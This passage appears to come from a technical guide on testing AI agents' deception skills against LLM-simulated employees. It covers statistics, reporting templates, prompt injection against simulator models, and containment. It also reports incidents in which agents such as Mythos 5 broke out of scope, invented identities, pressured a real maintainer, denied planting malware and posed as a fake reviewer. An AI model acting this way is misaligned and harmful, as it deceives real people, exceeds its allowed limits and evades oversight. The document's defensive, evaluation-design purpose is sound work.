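Suppose an agent got Martin's login in 20% of runs last year and its successor gets it in 50% this year. If the tester also moved Martin to a newer simulator model, that change may explain the increase. The tester can check by running the old agent against the new Martin. If it now succeeds in 40% of runs, most of the increase came from the change to Martin. If the old simulator model is still available, the tester can also run the new agent against the old Martin, because the new agent may outperform the old one against only one version of Martin.

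Changes of this size are plausible. Seshadri and colleagues found that a customer-service agent's success rate rose by nearly nine percentage points when they changed only the model simulating the customer, and they recommend reporting results for several simulator models. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested programming agents with users simulated by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Sessions with GPT-5.5 were often 1.5 to 2 times as long because it revealed its requirements more gradually. It also inspected the agents' work more and criticised it in more detail, and the agents finished with better results. *DV-World* (2026), a test of agents that draw charts, likewise attributes the agents' performance primarily to the intelligence of the model simulating the user.

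In those tests the simulated user wanted the agent to succeed. But a more intelligent employee might catch more lies, so a tester can't predict whether an upgrade will raise or lower the score. Keeping the old model for a year or two is the simplest protection. Where that isn't possible, testers can use the fixed human-written lure described earlier to detect a change in how the simulated employees respond, though it won't show whether the change affects every kind of message equally.

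Using the attacking agent's own model to play the employees may also bias the results. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle people's emotions, used simulators based on Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each simulator scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. Once the researchers removed those two models, the simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Their correlations with a human ranking were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70. A second simulator is therefore a good way to check whether a ranking depends on the first, but it is less reliable for checking whether people would rank the models the same way.

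Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. For deception, the smaller set could be a few lures from each agent, sent to consenting people in similar jobs.

### Sampling error

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs has an observed success rate of 30%, but its true rate could be much lower or higher. A suitable 95% interval for so few runs is the Wilson interval:

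[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%.

The textbook interval based on the normal distribution would be 2% to 58%. If the attack fails in all ten runs, that method gives a useless interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 28%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals from 15 samples contained the true rate 96% of the time, compared with 69% for intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results.

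AISI's results on "The Last Ones", its 32-step corporate network, show how little can be concluded from ten runs. AISI reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts, a later version in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The interval for 6 in 10 is 31% to 83%, which overlaps widely with the interval for 3 in 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence of improvement from its other range, which only the later version completed. The number of steps or stages an agent reaches is also more informative than a pass or fail.

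If credulity is low, most complete runs end at the employee and provide no data on the network. With c at 2% and f at 30%, only about 20 of 1,000 runs would get past Martin and about 6 would succeed, giving an interval of 0.3% to 1.3%. The tester could add 100 runs that start from his login. If the agent finishes in 30 of those, combining that result with the 20 logins in the first 1,000 runs again gives 0.6%, but narrows the interval to about 0.35% to 1.0%. The results can be combined this way only if the login in the added runs is like one obtained by deception, including any suspicion the deception leaves behind.

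AISI's open-source tool optstop could help divide the runs between the two stages. AISI describes it as running evaluations for longer where uncertainty is high and stopping once estimates are precise enough.

More runs do not correct an error in the personas. Suppose real technicians would comply with the agent's message 10% of the time, so true end-to-end success is 3%, but Martin complies 60% of the time. The tester will measure about 18%. After 10 runs, the interval would probably be wide enough to include the true 3% or come close to it. After 1,000 runs, it would extend from about 16% to 20%, far above the true rate.

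The runs may also all use the same persona, Martin. Even a thousand such runs would provide plenty of evidence about him but little about other technicians. A tester who wants to generalise should therefore use many personas and account for variation between personas, as well as between runs, when calculating uncertainty.

### Realistic or worst-case employees

A developer deciding whether to release a model could look at its attack success rate against human-like employees or against deliberately credulous ones. The choice can reverse the decision, since the same agent may succeed in 3% of runs against human-like employees and 20% against credulous ones.

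The argument for human-like employees is that decisions about risk require an estimate of what would probably happen. Ordinary caution stops many real attacks, so a test that removes it will overstate the danger. At a credulity of 97%, the agent's end-to-end success rate is 29%, almost the same as the 30% it would reach if given a login at the start. The simulated employee then adds little to an assumed-breach test beyond checking that the agent can write a message and build a login page. Most capable models would pass that check, so developers could not use this setting to tell which of them need stronger safeguards against deception.

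The first argument for credulous employees is that attackers choose their targets. If an attack has a 0.6% chance of working on a typical firm, an attacker who tries 1,000 firms can expect to breach six, and more by looking for firms with careless staff, so the average employee is the wrong guide. Second, models become more dangerous after the test as people give them better tools and larger budgets. AISI said its Zero Energy results should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Third, the human data behind a supposedly realistic setting may be poor, especially for telephone calls.

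AISI's statement was about what the models can do, not how often they would succeed against a working company. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same distinction about these results. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he did not take the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

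For a release decision, the credulous setting is better for ruling out a danger, and the human-like setting is better for estimating its size. If an agent with its safeguards switched off and plenty of attempts rarely succeeds against credulous staff, the developer has good reason to think it would also fail against more careful people. If it often succeeds, the developer should estimate the danger by multiplying the human-like success rate by the number of attacks the model might make possible. If no human data support that rate, the developer should rely on the credulous result.

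Even when set to be credulous, simulated employees should still behave like real people. In studies of human responses, 54% to 56% of volunteers clicked on the best tailored emails, and 77% of the secretaries given the least instruction disclosed a secret by telephone. Those rates are defensible worst cases for similar messages. Nobody has shown that any group of staff is as easy to fool as a credulity of 97% would imply.

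### A reporting template

Credulity depends on the message, so a label such as "10% credulity" is ambiguous unless the tester says which message it refers to. The fixed human-written lure is a convenient reference because it is the same for every agent. In the invented results below, the tester shifted Martin's log-odds of complying by the same amount for all messages. The 95% intervals in brackets come from 200 runs per setting for the agent's foothold and 100 runs that started with Martin's login.

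| Result | Suspicious Martin | Human-like Martin | Credulous Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the fixed human-written lure | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Complies with a bare request | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |
| Grants a legitimate request | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Agent gains a foothold | 9% (6–14%) | 25% (20–31%) | 65% (58–71%) |
| Agent finishes from the foothold | 30% (22–40%) | 30% (22–40%) | 30% (22–40%) |
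| End-to-end success | 2.7% (1.6–4.6%) | 7.5% (5–11%) | 20% (14–27%) |

The finishing rate is the same in each column because it comes from the same runs. The last row multiplies the two rows above it, so the tester should also run some attacks in full, from the first email to the payroll file, and check that the product roughly predicts their results.

The numbers need a description of the test beside them, with enough detail for somebody else to repeat it.

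| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective and starting point | Open last quarter's payroll file, starting from a mailbox and telephone line outside the company |
| People the agent must deceive | Martin only; nobody else has to approve |
| Limits on the agent | Two simulated working days, any number of messages, safeguards switched off |
| Simulator model | Exact version and temperature; not the attacking agent's own model |
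| Prompt version | Persona 14 and system prompt 6, with their full text attached |
| Source of the human-like setting | Reference messages from one partner company; no telephone data |
| Shared failure | Not relevant with one target; otherwise, the share of pairings in which both employees complied, next to the human figure |
| Changes since the last test | New simulator model; previous agent rerun against it |

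## Attacks that leave the scenario: exploiting the simulator and contacting real people

An attacking agent can get the payroll file by exploiting the language model that plays Martin Doyle, the simulated help-desk technician, or the software around that model. Neither method requires telling Martin anything that would fool a human technician. The agent may also leave the simulated company and try to deceive real people on the internet, which could harm them. In all these cases, the run no longer measures how well the agent deceives an employee.

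### Instructions aimed at the simulator model

An email to Martin can contain a prompt injection, which is hidden or disguised text meant to make an AI system follow a stranger's instructions. A human technician would ignore such text or find it baffling, but the simulator model might follow it and reveal the password regardless of the agent's story.

An agent that suspects Martin is a model has a reason to try this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5 had mistaken a real software developer for part of an exercise. When asked whether the developer was real, the model often argued that the designers had planted an AI-run persona as a target for prompt injection. The same argument would have been right about Martin. People also practise these attacks. NIST describes a public competition in which more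 than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as agents with tools, which is also how a simulated employee works.

The logs may contain signs of an injection, such as text in the email's source that a mail program would not display or a reply in which Martin stops sounding like a technician, but these don't prove that it worked. The tester can check by deleting the suspicious text and sending the rest of the email to a restored copy of Martin. If he complied in 80% of runs with the text and 2% without it, the agent's story contributed almost nothing. The tester can also send the full email to a different persona, because an injection may work equally well on a harassed technician and an idle one.

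If Martin sees only what a mail program would display, text hidden from human readers can't reach him. The software can also label each message as outside material that the model should read but not obey. The tester can try known injections on the staff before the test. Some injections will probably still get through, so someone should read the successful conversations and check whether the messages would have made sense to a person.

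### Reading the persona files

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports an experiment in which an attacking agent searched the files of a management machine that it shared with an AI defender. The agent found the defender's prompt, which contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and all the machines the defender managed. It used those credentials to bypass the defender's protections.

A persona file on that machine would have been just as exposed. The agent would have learned from it how busy Martin is, which suppliers he knows and what has got him into trouble before. In a careless design, the file would also have contained his password.

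In another run of the same study, the attacker found a new administrator password in the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands. That was a fair success, because a real company's logs can contain passwords too. A tester can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the file would exist in the company the range imitates.

An agent that has read a persona file may log in with a password that nobody disclosed or mention something that appears only in the file. To make this easier to spot, the tester can put the name of an unused account in a part of each file that the software never shows to the simulator model. If the agent tries that account, it has read the file.

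The researchers solved their problem by giving the attacker and the defender separate machines with separate file systems. The software that runs simulated employees also needs its own machine, which the attacking agent cannot reach from the range. This separation also protects the rest of the test equipment. When the study's attackers got stuck, they targeted the platform hosting the range, its management network and the defender's machine, until the researchers declared these out of scope.

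### Lures that suit one model

An agent may also write a message that looks ordinary but happens to work well on the simulator model, as Sato and colleagues' evolved lures may have done. The logs would then show many small variations on one email. The tester can try the version that worked on a second model, and can make this kind of search harder by limiting how many messages the agent can send.

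The tester also has to stop agents from passing what they learn to later agents. In AISI's July 2026 incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Restoring the range between runs prevents this only if the restore covers every machine an agent can write to.

### When an attack on a model is realistic

Some real companies use AI assistants to sort mail or review code, so an attacker's message may reach a model before it reaches a person. A range that prevents every prompt injection would leave out this danger. The tester can instead give the simulated company an AI assistant, identify it as an AI in the company's documents, and limit its access to what a real assistant would have.

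Attacks on the assistant then need a separate score. Suppose the agent gets the payroll file in 30 of 200 runs. It persuades Martin in 18, injects instructions into the AI assistant in 8, and exploits a fault in the range in 4 by injecting instructions into the model that plays Martin. The agent has breached the company in the first 26 of these runs, but only the 18 in which it persuades Martin are evidence that it can deceive people.

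### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may treat deceiving Martin as harmless if it infers that he is simulated. But it may refuse to deceive anyone if it infers that the tester is checking its conduct, and its low score could then be mistaken for a lack of skill.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI looked for both beliefs in the written reasoning of eight models. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts, and measured how often the models attacked outsiders instead.

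| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is hard to interpret because the model usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were invented. It might have shown more restraint on the real internet, but its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

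The newer Anthropic models' low rates are uncertain for the opposite reason. These models suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

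Models sometimes conclude that they are in a simulation even when nobody is testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. So a model that says it is in a simulation may be wrong. Its written reasoning may also not reflect what drives its behaviour.

These results concern restraint, and they don't show whether an agent that recognises a test also puts less effort into its lures. A tester could check this by telling the agent, in half of the runs, that it has permission to deceive every employee of the simulated company. If it succeeds more often in those runs, its score in the other runs partly reflects reluctance. It is better not to tell the agent that the employees are language models, because that would invite prompt injection.

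Designers can also remove clues that reveal the test, but this is difficult. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Such traces show the agent that the simulated company is not real and give it a real person's name.

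### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking exercise took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs (21%).

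The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve hidden data. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched public GitHub projects for words related to the exercise. It found an unrelated project, apparently mistook it for part of the task, and submitted a change containing malicious code.

To get the change approved, the agent created fake identities and pressured a real maintainer of the project. AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), describes emails to both maintainers from invented people. When somebody publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and planned to wait a few minutes so that the two posts would not look coordinated.

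The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a member of the public was testing the code out of suspicion. The agent had found a target, invented a pretext and changed its approach when challenged. A range with simulated employees is meant to measure these behaviours, but here the agent used them on real people who had not agreed to take part.

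**Causes.** AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or explained what they could use the internet for. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

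The Institute also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely similar events are elsewhere. It was also unsure how much the agent understood that its targets were real.

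Järviniemi and colleagues later examined that last question by replaying the run with simulated tool results. They added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's notes, including that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when they stopped to ask the model about the attack, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person.

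When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

People outside AISI disagree about what the incident means. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the idea that the agent "went rogue", because people had asked it to hack and had created the conditions for the incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes. Both views give range designers reason not to rely on the agent's restraint.

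### The misconfiguration at Irregular

An agent can also attack a real target because the tester has given it false information. Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access during a set of hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The invented target in one test had the same name as a real domain, so a model broke into a real website, found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular identified no effects beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests and began fixing the environment.

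Anthropic found similar errors when it reviewed 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after being told they were in an offline simulation. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the models' instructions also set no limit on where they could search for the hidden information.

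Explaining more clearly who was real might have helped in these cases, but it did not reliably stop Mythos 5 in the AISI replays. A safe design has to work even for agents that a clearer explanation would not stop, and AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Keeping mail and calls inside

The range's mail server should deliver only to addresses inside the range. If the agent writes to anyone else, the server can store the message and return an ordinary delivery failure. The telephone exchange has no outside line and can answer calls to real suppliers or the emergency services with a recorded message. The agent can download its tools from a local collection the tester prepared.

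The simulated employees need the same containment as the agent. If Martin's browser can reach the internet, the agent can ask him to open a real website or forward a message to a real person, and Martin may comply because he is helpful. The risk is greater if an outside company provides the simulator model, because the software then needs an internet connection to reach it. That connection should run from the separate machine that holds the personas and carry only requests to the model.

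Open internet access can also make a test's results unreliable without harming anybody. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent appeared to have solved 19 of 27 challenges in one lab, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agent had looked up published solutions. NIST found from transcripts that GPT-5 had used online solutions in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one.

**Invented names.** Designers should check the names of the company, its suppliers and its staff against real ones. A domain ending such as ".test", which nobody can register, is safe but may reveal the test to the agent. Designers who want an ordinary-looking address can register the domain themselves, so that any message that escapes goes to them and not to a stranger. Common names such as Martin Doyle will always belong to somebody, so they are safe only if the agent can't look them up and write to the people it finds.

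The agent's written instructions should list the people, addresses and networks it may approach, and state that everybody else is off limits. A list of forbidden targets is weaker because nobody can list every stranger. Mythos 5 occasionally argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because he wasn't on the list of exclusions. Even a good list is only an instruction, so it can't replace the technical barriers.

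**Live monitoring.** Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. In a closed range, monitoring software can stop a run as soon as the agent contacts an outside address, tries to register an account on a public service or names a person who isn't in the designers' records. Reading the agent's reasoning helps but isn't enough. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model had concluded that the attack was acceptable. The software should therefore act on what the agent does, regardless of the reasons it gives.

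**The task should be solvable.** Before the test, someone who knows the intended route should complete it in the exact version of the range that the agent will face. AISI is adding such checks because it thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a real platform, began in a similar way. About 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message board, where the first message, according to Redwood Research, asked for help with an impossible hacking task.

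Simulated employees make this check harder because their caution affects whether the task is solvable. If Martin is the only way in and almost never complies, the task is nearly impossible even though every machine works. A tester who wants a very suspicious Martin should therefore expect more attempts to leave the scenario, and should let the agent stop and report failure without penalty.

### Whether simulated targets would have kept the agent inside

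Perhaps Mythos 5 would have left the maintainers alone if the range had contained somebody to deceive. Agents look for people when other routes fail. An attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sent 21 phishing emails to a network where no user could read them. If the range included a simulated technician, an agent might write to him instead, and its emails would stay on a server the tester controls.

However, an extra route might not have kept agents inside the scenario, since some agents in the AISI incident left even though the intended route was open. A cautious technician might also have refused to help, leaving the agent stuck again. Simulated employees could even make the problem worse. Mythos 5 called the real maintainers "personas" and argued that an exercise like this one would use only invented people. In a range with simulated staff, that would be true of everyone inside, so an agent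 would be more likely to assume it of people outside too.

Nobody has tested this. A tester could run the same challenge with and without simulated employees and count how often the agent tried to approach outsiders, using a simulated internet so that no message could reach a real person. If Mythos 5 did so in 21% of runs without employees, as it did at AISI, the tester would need about 190 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate.
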